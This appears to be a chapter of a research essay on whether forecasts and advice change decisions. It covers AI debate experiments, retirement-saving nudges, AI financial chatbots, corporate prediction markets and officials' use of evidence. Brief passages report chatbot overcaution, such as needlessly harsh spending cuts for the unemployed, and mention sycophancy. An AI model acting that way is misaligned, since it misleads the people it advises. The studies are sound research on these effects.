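Two experiments have tested whether people judge better after watching AIs argue. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about Covid-19 were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate between two AIs, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a single AI argued for a randomly assigned answer. When the single AI argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of them kept their answer. People skeptical of mainstream views on Covid-19 also became more accurate after debates, though their advantage over skeptics who heard a single AI could have been due to chance.

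In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single AI made no significant difference. A vote among people who had each read a debate raised accuracy more, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, but letting them discuss it first added nothing. When AIs were the judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but, if anything, made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, so a busy official shouldn't assume that a cheap AI can judge the debate instead.

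These gains are real but modest. People who guessed at random would have been right half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score after debate was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The comparison also favors debate, because the single AI argued for whichever answer it was assigned. Neither experiment compared debate with an intent-aligned adviser, which would try to find the right answer.

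### Markets and traceable forecasts

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander proposes handling rival AI forecasts by letting the AIs bet against each other in prediction markets. People could then trust whichever AI wins the others' money, or ignore the AIs and use the market price. Human markets often have too few traders for the price to be reliable, but hundreds of AIs could cheaply bet on each question.

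A market makes selective reporting expensive. Suppose the wall's opponents announce that the sea has only a 5 percent chance of flooding the town next year, when the honest forecast is 20 percent. To keep the market price at 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the town floods, they would have to keep selling contracts at that price and pay out an average of 20 cents on each.

This works much less well for distant events. If the same contract pays out in 2046, a trader who buys it at 5 cents can expect to quadruple her money in 20 years, which is only about 7 percent a year. At 10 cents she can expect 3.5 percent, and may prefer a safe bond. The price could therefore stay at half the true probability for years because traders have little reason to correct it. A market on economic growth also can't settle how a tax law affected growth. Alexander concedes that there is no way to write a conditional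 market's rules so that it pays out on a causal claim.

Another remedy is a public forecast in which people can trace every step. AIs would research a question together and publish their sources, their assumptions and their failed searches for contrary evidence. Because nobody would be competing for a prize, the AIs could spend as much effort on explaining a forecast as on making it.

Bertran and colleagues' results give this some support. Their AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected more than half of those in which the AI had been looking for support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. But the AI's instructions still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed. The Joint Committee published its models, weights and assumptions in 2017, but legislators who disliked the result dismissed it anyway.

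A record of one run doesn't show how many others somebody discarded. Miao and colleagues suggest using AI agents to map the range of reasonable analyses and then reporting an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. The opponents' figure of $6.4 million for the sea wall would have an m-value of about 0.03, which should make the town suspicious.

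The town could also ask the two groups to agree on the question, the assumptions and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and then publish every run. The average of all 40 runs would usually be within $1 million of the true $12 million. Seeing this average might persuade opponents who doubted that the wall was worth its cost, but not those who live on a hill and don't want to pay for it.

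## Whether showing people their financial future makes them save

Retirement saving should be one of the easier long-term choices to improve with a forecast, because the person who gives up money now is the one who gets it back later. Long before chatbots, researchers showed people their financial futures in classes, letters and altered photographs, and several measured how much those people then saved.

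### How present bias works

In the 1990s the economists David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed what became the usual model of present bias. It has two parameters. Delta (δ) is ordinary patience, and a person multiplies a benefit by δ for every month she has to wait for it. Beta (β) is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. If *uₜ* is the benefit she gets *t* months from now, she values her prospects today at

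*u₀* + β(δ*u₁* + δ²*u₂* + δ³*u₃* + …).

If β is 1, she sticks to her plans unless she learns something new. If it is less than 1, she may abandon them when the time comes.

Suppose a saver has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, so she discounts any future benefit by 30%, however far off it is. In January she considers giving up $100 in February in return for $130 in March. Both amounts are in the future, so she values them at $70 and $91 and plans to save. In February the $100 is available immediately, so she values it in full. She still values the $130 at $91, so she spends the $100.

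If her adviser tells her in February that she would get $130 in March, nothing changes, because she already knew. If it tells her that she would get $150, she values that at $105 and saves. She saves only if she expects more than $100 ÷ 0.7, or about $143, so a forecast makes her save only if she had expected less than that and will in fact get more. Raising her estimate from $110 to $140 would make no difference, even though both figures are good returns for a month. If she had been expecting $150, an honest forecast of $130 would make her stop saving.

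Joining a pension plan is a little different, because she can do it on any day and only has to do it once. Suppose the paperwork is as unpleasant to her as losing $50, and each month's delay costs her $20 in retirement. Joining today feels like losing $50. Joining next month feels like losing 0.7 × ($50 + $20) = $49, so she waits. Next month she does the same calculation and waits again. After a year she has lost $240 by putting off paperwork that was only as unpleasant as losing $50.

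A forecast of how poor she will be if she never joins may not help, because she intends to join next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive about her own present bias. If her adviser could convince her that she would otherwise put off joining for a year, she would compare $50 today with 0.7 × ($50 + $240) = $203 and join at once. Like the plant manager who keeps postponing her repairs, she may most need a forecast of her own behavior, which she may find hard to believe.

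### Lessons, statements and letters

For years the evidence on financial education looked discouraging. In 2014 Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer combined the existing studies and found that financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in financial behavior (quoted in a presentation by Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2021). If half the people in a study took a course and half didn't, the two groups would differ by about 0.06 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who took the course would then behave better financially than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the course had no effect.

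*Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) combines 76 randomized experiments with more than 160,000 people, and its results are more hopeful. On average, education improved both what people knew and what they did. The effects were at least three times as large as in earlier work and similar to those of teaching in other subjects. They can still be small, though, because the earlier effect was very small. In the example above, an effect three times as large would raise 52 in 100 to about 55.

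Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2023), in *Disparities in financial literacy, pension planning, and saving behavior*, tested something closer to a personal forecast than a lesson on compound interest. In a large field experiment, they gave people a digital tool that showed all their public and private pension claims in one overview, then tracked their behavior through bank records. People with the tool were less uncertain about their pensions. Average savings rose, especially among those who knew least about finance. The model predicts this if many of those people had been saving too little out of ignorance.

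In *What will my account really be worth?* (2014), Goda, Manchester and Sojourner ran the closest test of what an AI forecaster would do. They sent university employees projections of their retirement income, along with information about enrolling in the savings plan, and compared their contributions with those of a control group. Those who received the projections contributed more, but the average increase was small. An AI adviser could make a more accurate projection and explain it better, but the employee would still have to decide to spend less.

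Some workers can see the benefit of saving without a projection. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes, $100 becomes $150, which is enough to tempt even the saver with a β of 0.7. In 2011, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied workers who were old enough to withdraw their contributions without a penalty, so those who contributed too little gave up part of their pay. Many did so anyway, and telling them what they were losing produced no statistically significant increase in their contributions. The amounts at stake were large compared with the $100 example, so the workers probably put off the paperwork or paid little attention to what they were told.

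When a saving campaign succeeds, people may be borrowing to fund the extra deposits. *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) points out that researchers usually look at the savings account and not at where the deposits came from. A saver who puts $100 into an account paying 3 percent, then borrows $100 on a credit card at 20 percent to get through the month, loses about $17 a year.

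### Pictures of an older self

A person may know exactly what she will need at 70 and still care little about it, because her older self seems like somebody else. *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to change this by showing people their own aged faces. In the first experiment, 50 people with an average age of about 20 looked into a mirror in virtual reality. Half saw themselves as they were, and half saw themselves at about 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who had seen their older selves put an average of $172 into a retirement fund, and the others put in $80.

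A later experiment is more useful here because it gave everyone the same forecast. Forty-two students used a slider to choose how much of their pay to put into a pension, from nothing to 10 percent. As they moved it, they all saw their resulting income now and in retirement. One group also saw a photograph of themselves altered to look older, which looked happier as their retirement income rose. The other group saw a current photograph, which looked sadder as their present income fell. The group with the aged photographs chose to save 6.76 percent of their pay on average, and the other group 5.20 percent. So a picture can affect how much people choose to save even when they already have accurate numbers.

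People might just have been moving the slider toward whatever made the face smile, so Hershfield and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 adults and photographs whose expressions never changed. The gap was about as large, with average choices of 6.17 and 4.41 percent.

The four experiments were small, with about 150 people in total, and nearly all the money was imaginary. Two of the four results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. People chose within minutes of seeing their older faces, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

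Hershfield and Daniel Goldstein, a co-author of the 2011 paper, later helped test the idea on real savings. In August 2018 they and their colleagues sent eight messages each to 48,853 Mexicans who had pension accounts with the same company and used a savings app. Messages to the control group encouraged them to save. Messages to the treatment group invited them to take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years and decide how much to save for the person in the picture. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28 percent of the treatment group took a selfie, a high share for messages from a pension company.

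Very few of them saved anything. In the treatment group, 412 people (1.7 percent) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5 percent) in the control group. That is one extra contributor for every 120 people who took a selfie. The treatment had no significant effect on the two main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, which were how many people set up regular deposits and how many contributed at all. They added one-time contributions as an outcome later, so the positive result deserves some caution.

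The treatment group contributed 54 percent more money in total, but Robalino and colleagues warn that this result depends on a few hundred people. More than 98 percent of the people invited to see their older selves contributed nothing, and the extra saving averaged about 24 pesos ($1.20) per person invited. The campaign may still have been worth running because messages and selfies cost almost nothing, and the same is probably true of cheap AI advice.

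An AI developed at MIT lets young adults chat with a simulation of their older selves. In *Future You* (2024), an experiment with 344 participants, the conversation made people feel less anxious and more connected to their future selves. *Future You* (2025), a follow-up with 92 people, compared the psychological effects of text, voice and avatar versions. Neither study shows that anyone saved more. People who feel closer to their future selves do tend to have more savings, but the Mexican trial is a reason to doubt that a brief feeling of closeness will lead to many deposits.

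*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) comes closer to measuring a decision. Its 192 participants were facing a life choice, and some talked to avatars of themselves 30 years older who had "lived through" different options, including one suggested by the AI. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, 20 percent of people who talked to three such avatars said they would choose the AI's suggestion. In the control group, less than 3 percent said they would choose a path they hadn't considered before. It isn't known whether any of them acted on that choice.

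The avatars described only happy futures, because the researchers knew that imagining bad ones can distress people. This makes the avatars poor forecasts, because someone who is saving too little needs to see a future in which she runs out of money at 78.

### Saving without deciding every month

In January, the saver in the model wants to save, so another approach is to make that decision binding. If she foresees that she will spend the $100 in February, she should be willing to pay up to $21 in January to prevent it, because in January she values saving the money at $91 and spending it at $70. A naive saver wouldn't pay anything, because she expects to keep to her plan.

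In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published a test of this with customers of a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the customer chose. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only advantage. Only a minority opened one, but that was enough to raise average savings among everyone who got the offer. The result suggests that some people know they are present-biased and will act on it. Most customers declined, which fits Ericson and Laibson's observation that people usually pay very little to bind themselves.

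Automatic enrollment doesn't require that self-knowledge. The employer puts new workers into the pension plan, and anyone who objects can leave. Workers now have to do paperwork to leave the plan instead of to join it, which helps keep them in. A related policy, automatic escalation, raises each worker's contribution rate every year unless the worker refuses. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, about 40 percent of American workers in private industry are now in plans with automatic enrollment, and a law passed in 2022 requires most new workplace plans to have both policies.

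The first estimates of how much automatic enrollment and automatic escalation raise saving were too high. They were based on how much people were contributing under each system and left out much of what happened afterwards. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed workers in nine retirement plans and accounted for those who changed jobs, lost employer contributions by leaving early or withdrew their savings when they left. In the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by only 0.6 percent of income and automatic escalation by 0.3 percent, or $300 and $150 a year for someone earning $50,000. The study also found that only 40 percent of workers with automatic escalation accepted even the first increase.

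At firms that introduced both policies together, new workers initially appeared to save 3.5 percent of income more than workers hired before the change. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that the gap fell to 0.8 percent once the researchers used people's actual behavior. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018), an earlier study of a different kind, found a similar effect for enrollment alone. After eight years, enrollment had added 4 to 5 percent of a worker's first-year pay to retirement balances, or a little over half a percent per year.

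This is still a better result than most forecasts or pictures have achieved, and the workers didn't have to learn anything. But automatic enrollment settles only one decision. Whenever a worker changes jobs, she may be able to withdraw the money, and her present bias could lead her to do so.

Simple advice can sometimes work as well as automatic saving for a while. Banerjee, Martínez and Puentes (2026), in *Better strategies for saving more*, compared three approaches in Chile: an automatic savings plan, monthly reminders and a package of rules of thumb about careful spending. The automatic plan and the rules of thumb could both raise savings for a year. A rule such as "never borrow to buy clothes" doesn't include a forecast, but a person can remember it in a shop.

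### What AI financial advice has changed so far

About half of adults in the United States and Britain say they have used AI for financial guidance. The advice they get is mostly sensible. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending, saving and investing. They then simulated lifetimes in which people followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year, through changes in jobs, pay and share prices.

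Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 saved by the age of 30, whereas many real people of all ages have very little. In terms of the model above, the chatbot advised people as if they had an unusually high δ. So it doesn't seem to flatter people who would rather spend, though it was reasonable to worry that it would, given how sycophantic chatbots can be about other things. Its worst mistakes were being too cautious. For example, it told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

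The advice also depended on the question. People who had never used AI for financial guidance wrote questions that led the chatbot to recommend saving less, and following its answers would have left them with about 5 percent less wealth at 60 than people with experience. In a typical question quoted by MIT Sloan, someone asked where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that. An AI can answer that well without the person learning that $25 a month is too little to retire on.

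The simulated savers always did what the chatbot recommended. Real people seem to follow AI advice only partway, based on an experiment with 400 South Korean employees in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Each employee divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 investments, saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then make changes. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. Most people moved toward the advice, but those who made changes went only about halfway. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. The advice came from models that were current in spring 2024, and a conversation with a newer one might have more influence.

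Chatbots can have a large effect on people's choices when one option is plainly better. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot that recommended the worse fund was just as persuasive when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

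But picking a better fund doesn't require anyone to spend less today, so present bias hardly affects the choice. These experiments test whether AI can correct a mistake about investments, and they are much weaker evidence about whether it can get people to save more. If savers also moved 37 percent of the way toward advice about how much to save, someone who was saving 4 percent of her pay and heard that she needed to save 10 percent would raise her rate to about 6.2 percent. The real figure may well be lower, because she would have to spend less every month.

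One recent experiment did ask people to give up money, though for other people instead of their future selves. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and some with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither conversation changed how much they gave. Generosity isn't the same as patience, so this is only weak evidence about saving, but it does show that people can like an adviser without changing what they do with their money.

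Choukhmane has said that little is known about whether people act on AI financial advice, and surveys are a poor way to find out. In one described by the Star-Telegram, people who consulted both AI and human advisers were 254 percent more likely to be saving for retirement. But people who already mean to save are presumably more likely to ask for advice, so the advice may have had little effect. A randomized trial would be much better evidence, and one led from Stanford, *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, is adding AI tools to a college personal finance course until May 2027. It will track what students do through credit records, which show debts better than savings.

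### An adviser that does the paperwork

An AI might help a present-biased saver more by reducing the effort of saving than by telling her about the future. Suppose it fills in the pension forms, which cuts her cost of joining from the equivalent of $50 to $5. From today's point of view, waiting another month would cost her 0.7 × ($5 + $20) = $17.50. That is more than the $5 cost of joining now, so she joins today without needing a forecast or a picture of herself at 70.

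But the same help makes it easier to take the money out. Suppose she has $100 in the plan that will grow to $130 if she leaves it there, and that future $130 is worth $91 to her today. If withdrawing the money is $15 worth of trouble, she would gain only $85, so she leaves it alone. If her AI reduces the trouble to $1 worth, she would gain $99, so she cashes out. Automatic enrollment works because people don't bother to undo it, and a helpful assistant could remove much of that protection.

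When she joins, she could ask the AI to make her wait a month before any withdrawal. In the model that would be enough, because both the $100 and the $130 would then be in the future and she would prefer the $130. But an adviser that always followed her latest instruction would cancel the waiting period as soon as she asked.

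## Corporate prediction markets and what managers did with them

In a company, the people who see trouble coming often can't do anything about it, and may have good reason to keep quiet. Since the 1990s, some companies have tried to get around this by letting employees bet on sales, deadlines and products. These prediction markets mostly forecast somewhat better than the companies' usual methods, but few of them lasted. If companies dropped them because they were expensive and awkward to run, a cheap AI forecaster may fare better, but if managers preferred not to know, they may ignore the AI too.

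### How an internal market works

Suppose the chemical firm opens a market in contracts that pay $1 if its pumps fail within three years. An engineer who thinks failure is 80 percent likely can expect to profit by buying below 80 cents, and an accountant who thinks it is 30 percent likely can expect to profit by selling above 30 cents. If they and their colleagues stop trading at 65 cents, the board can read the price as a 65 percent chance of failure. If the trading is anonymous, nobody has to tell the plant manager to her face that her pumps may fail.

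In a small market, a buyer may not find a seller. Software can solve this by always offering a price, which rises as people buy and falls as they sell. Under a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, someone who moves the probability of failure from *p* to *q* eventually gains

*b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the pumps fail, or *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if they don't,

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is $100, an engineer who moves the price from 50 to 80 cents gains $47 if the pumps fail and loses $92 if they last. If she is right that failure is 80 percent likely, she can expect to make about $19, and she would expect less from moving the price anywhere else. The firm can't lose more than $69 on a market that opens at 50 cents, however many people trade.

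Markets can also forecast amounts. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Chen and Plott (2002) describe 12 markets they ran at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, mostly to forecast monthly sales. They divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each, which paid $1 if the result fell in that range. For example, if contracts for 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units trade at 20, 50 and 30 cents, expected sales are (0.2 × 50) + (0.5 × 150) + (0.3 × 250) = 160 units. Each market had between 7 and 26 participants, who traded at lunchtime and in the evening for a week with money and contracts the organizers gave them.

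### How accurate the markets were

Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the 12 results, and the market was closer on six of those eight. The improvement was small, with average errors of 22 percent for the official forecasts and 20 percent for the markets. One month the company sold 1,152 units of a product after an official forecast of 1,838 and a market forecast of 1,794, so the market was closer but still too far off to be much use. Managers also used the official forecasts to set quotas and pay. At Intel, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, a related betting system beat the official sales forecast 59 percent of the time.

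The largest study is by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, who found that markets at three companies reduced squared error by up to 25 percent compared with experts. The companies were Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate that the published version calls Firm X. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft identifies it as Koch Industries and gives these comparisons:

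| Company | Subject | Forecast it competed with | Reduction in squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | Official expert forecast | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google | Demand for products | Estimates used to set up the market | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Koch | Economic figures, in several ranges | Estimates used to set up the market | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | Estimates used to set up the market | 9% | 0.002 |

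A 25 percent cut in squared error means the typical error falls by only about 13 percent. Ford's result is the most impressive because its experts' forecasts guided production, but it covers just 13 weeks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Google's result is statistically much stronger, but its market was compared with product managers who were only helping to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and who may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster would.

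Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. By the draft's estimates, a contract on finishing a project on time that traded at 50 cents was worth about 25. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress management. But the optimism also grew the day after Google's share price rose, which looks more like mood than strategy. The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out. A company that closes its market after a short trial may therefore see only the market's worst forecasts.

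Most of these forecasts covered no more than the next few months. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, advise companies to start by asking about the next quarter instead of the next year, because people learn faster from quick results. So the markets can't show whether anyone could forecast a pump failure three years ahead. They are better evidence about what managers do with forecasts.

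### Forecasts that managers used

Google's markets covered more than 60 percent of its quarterly company goals, and the prices appeared on the home page of its internal website. For six quarters in a row, the company failed to meet one of those goals, which was to hire a senior executive for an important project. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive admitted that the harsh betting on the goal showed employees had expected the failure, and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". By then, management had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and it met the goal that quarter.

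This is a documented case of a manager responding to a market, though six failures might have prompted the same response without one. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure the effect of markets by randomly choosing which goals would get one, but found that Google had too few suitable goals to detect any plausible effect.

Ford used a market to predict which new features would appeal to focus groups. In 2011 it announced that, based on the trading, it would leave a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner out of future models. In the two weeks of data that Cowgill and Zitzewitz analyzed, this was the least accurate of the markets, because traders greatly overrated features that had only lukewarm support. That error would lead Ford to keep too many features, so it doesn't suggest that dropping these two was a mistake. Chen and Plott mention anecdotal evidence that Hewlett-Packard's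 official forecasters took that company's market into account more than once.

These forecasts were fairly easy to accept. Probably no one's career depended on the vacuum cleaner, and the Google executive could present the bad news along with a solution.

### How the markets ended

*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than 20 large companies that have tried prediction markets and says that most used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended. That suggests nobody inside the company wanted the markets enough to take over the work, but it doesn't show why.

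Google's first prediction market, Prophit, began in 2005 as a project employees ran in the time Google allowed them for their own ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, it wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Yagudin and colleagues also say it ended after its main advocates left. Neither account mentions an executive closing it over an unwelcome forecast. Google could have assigned someone else to run it, so the founders' departure explains the timing better than it explains the lack of interest.

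In 2020, a group of employees facing the uncertainty of the pandemic launched a successor, Gleangen. By the end of 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, which Schwarz and Taylor describe as fairly accurate. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid it much attention when making decisions. People seemed to use it most to work out when they would have to return to the office. These are the impressions of a few employees, who might not have known what executives were reading.

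The second market, unlike the first, didn't close. Dan Schwarz, its creator, still called it Google's current market in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). So a market can survive for years and attract thousands of traders without any clear sign that it affects what the company does.

The closures that look most like deliberate ignorance happened at unnamed companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say they know of four firms where senior management had a prediction market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a debacle that they think most readers would have heard of. They are careful researchers with unusually good access, but they call these cases anecdotes. Outsiders can't check whether the forecasts were right or what else the managers knew.

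### Why managers might not want the forecast

Hanson has long argued that companies avoid good forecasts because they make managers accountable. When a project fails, its manager likes to say that no one could have foreseen it. Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand* argues that this excuse works less well if a public record shows that the company's employees gave the project a high chance of failing. A market price can also interfere with office politics. Yagudin and colleagues quote Hanson's example of a hiring committee whose chair wants a candidate who is good for the chair's faction, and so has no use for a public estimate of who would be best for the company.

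The economist Tyler Cowen suggested related reasons in Marginal Revolution's *Why don't more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006), namely that markets would reveal how badly most senior managers predict the future and that they turn many employees into "losers" in companies that depend on morale.

The four closures are what one would expect if Hanson is right, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that management might have had better reasons for them. Managers may already have known about the problems, in which case the market was mainly spreading the bad news among employees. Publishing the odds could also make a team less likely to meet a deadline, if people work harder when they think they will probably meet it than when they have seen odds of 20 percent. And a forecast that an important project will fail could move the share price, so a listed company might have to stop employees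 from trading its shares or tell investors early.

### Cost, law and minor questions

That last problem also limited the markets that stayed open. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Cowen in *My Conversation with Hal Varian* (2019) that Google most wanted forecasts about matters like acquisitions. But anyone who saw the prediction market's price would have become an insider under securities law. Google therefore ran no markets on the goals that most affected its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

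Cowen replied that some countries have allowed insider trading or failed to enforce the rules against it, and companies there don't seem to use prediction markets either. This is a good objection to insider trading law as a general explanation of why companies don't use prediction markets, but it doesn't refute Varian's account of Google.

Markets also take up employees' time. Google's prizes cost only $10,000 a quarter, but Yagudin and colleagues roughly guess that the traders' time was worth $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. To keep people interested, Google devoted a third of its markets to "fun" topics. But at Koch, 57 of the 58 people invited took part, averaging 220 trades each, with no reward except recognition. Even a thinly traded market would be more accurate than the methods most organizations use for most decisions, according to notes from Open Philanthropy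 (2014).

More basically, an accurate forecast is worthless if it doesn't change a decision. In the plant manager's case, repairs cost $2 million and a failure would cost about $7.5 million in today's money, so the repairs are worth making if the chance of failure is above about 27 percent. If the board already puts the chance at 60 percent, a market forecast of 90 percent adds nothing. If the board puts it at 10 percent, a correct market forecast of 60 percent is worth an average of (0.6 × $7.5 million) − $2 million = $2.5 million.

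Many corporate markets resembled the first case. Yagudin and colleagues note that a better sales forecast doesn't necessarily help a company sell more, and that managers may do the same things to rescue a late project whatever its odds. Questions that would matter are often hard to turn into contracts with clear rules. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, mwstory, who advises organizations, gives a similar reason for nearly always steering clients away from them. Players want a fair and enjoyable game, which calls for simple questions, so the organization gets better forecasts of things it cares less about.

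Companies readily buy software that forecasts sales, staff turnover and even how long projects will take, which is evidence against Hanson's explanation. If managers hated accurate forecasts as such, this software should be hard to sell. But a manager who buys it can usually decide who sees its output, whereas everyone at Google could see the market's prices. Hanson's explanation may therefore apply mostly to forecasts that a manager can't keep private.

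Koch's experience fits several of the explanations. Almost all its markets were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections, so they embarrassed nobody at the company, and as a private firm it had no public shareholders. It also wanted its managers to become better forecasters, a goal that didn't depend on the prices. The data cover nearly five years of its markets, but Koch may have ended them later. Information Transfer Economics (2015) relays a remark by Hanson that the companies in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study discontinued their markets.

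Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies don't adopt prediction markets than they are about why, which seems right. High costs and weak demand explain the documented closures at least as well as embarrassment does, and the best evidence for embarrassment is the four anonymous cases.

### What an AI forecaster changes

A cheap AI forecaster removes most practical obstacles. It needs no traders, prizes or fun questions, and it can answer in minutes. It also largely removes Varian's problem, because an executive could ask about an acquisition without showing the question to thousands of employees. Even a small improvement in decisions would justify $8 a question. By contrast, Yagudin and colleagues think a company running a market might not notice a 20 percent improvement and would abandon the market after the trial.

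AI also helps with questions that are too vague for a contract. In his Asterisk essay, Schwarz argues that people who want a forecast usually also want an explanation, some history and the chance to ask what to do next. A chatbot can provide all of these, so he expects people to prefer it to a market even when the chatbot is less accurate. Schwarz runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in this being true. But he also spent years at Google and then Metaculus trying to get people to use the alternatives.

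His experience at Metaculus suggests that demand for good forecasts may be weak. By his account, the platform has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. They are free to read, so price can't be the only obstacle. However, most Metaculus questions are about public events, whereas an AI could answer questions about one company's own pumps.

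Companies are probably getting many AI forecasts already without calling them that. Schwarz gives the example of asking ChatGPT for the biggest risks in a business plan. He also cites an OpenAI analysis that found about 81 percent of work-related messages to ChatGPT involved handling information or activities such as making decisions, giving advice and solving problems. Much of the advice must rest on implicit forecasts. Collier's interview with Schwarz, *Behind the scenes*, includes a similar prediction that within five years people will simply get their forecasts from AI. But the 81 percent figure measures how people use chatbots, not whether companies decide differently as a result. A study could provide better evidence by comparing similar projects with and without an AI forecast and recording which ones managers canceled, delayed or repaired.

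None of this helps with a manager who doesn't want the forecast on record. She may be more willing to ask an AI, since it can tell her privately that the pumps will probably fail. But the answer is also easier to ignore when nobody else knows she has it. If the pumps fail, she can still say that no one could have foreseen it. An adviser aligned with her has no obvious reason to tell the board.

The board can ask its own AI, and bosses do sometimes want this sort of information. Rhode, in *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, recalls that senior people at Microsoft set up the first internal market he heard of, to learn whether a project manager would meet a deadline. But asking can look like an accusation. Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* points out that while few firms use prediction markets, proposing one for a project suggests that people aren't telling the truth about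 it. If most projects had a market, refusing one would look like hiding something. AI forecasts are cheap enough for a board to require one for every large project and every postponed repair, so no manager would have to feel singled out.

The board's AI would still depend on what people told it. Markets appealed partly because employees could profit from knowledge they would never have volunteered in a meeting. Companies may lose less than they fear by giving this up. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experiments which found that markets absorb public information much better than private information. But an engineer who had noticed a cracked valve could at least have bet on it anonymously. If the board's AI reads only the plant manager's maintenance reports, it will learn about the valve only if the manager chose to mention it.

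## Whether officials act on evidence and warnings

Several experiments have found that officials want evidence, and in at least one of them the evidence changed what governments did. This may be surprising, because the losses officials could prevent usually fall on other people, which seems to give them even less reason than managers to act on a forecast.

### Mayors who learned that a policy worked

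The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments there with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own town. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real study of such a program had found. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth roughly $36.

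Officials who saw a study's result generally moved their estimates toward it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs. They gave larger studies more weight, but not as much more as a standard statistical model would. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another, so the model would have given it 38 times as much weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs. The officials gave it only about five times as much.

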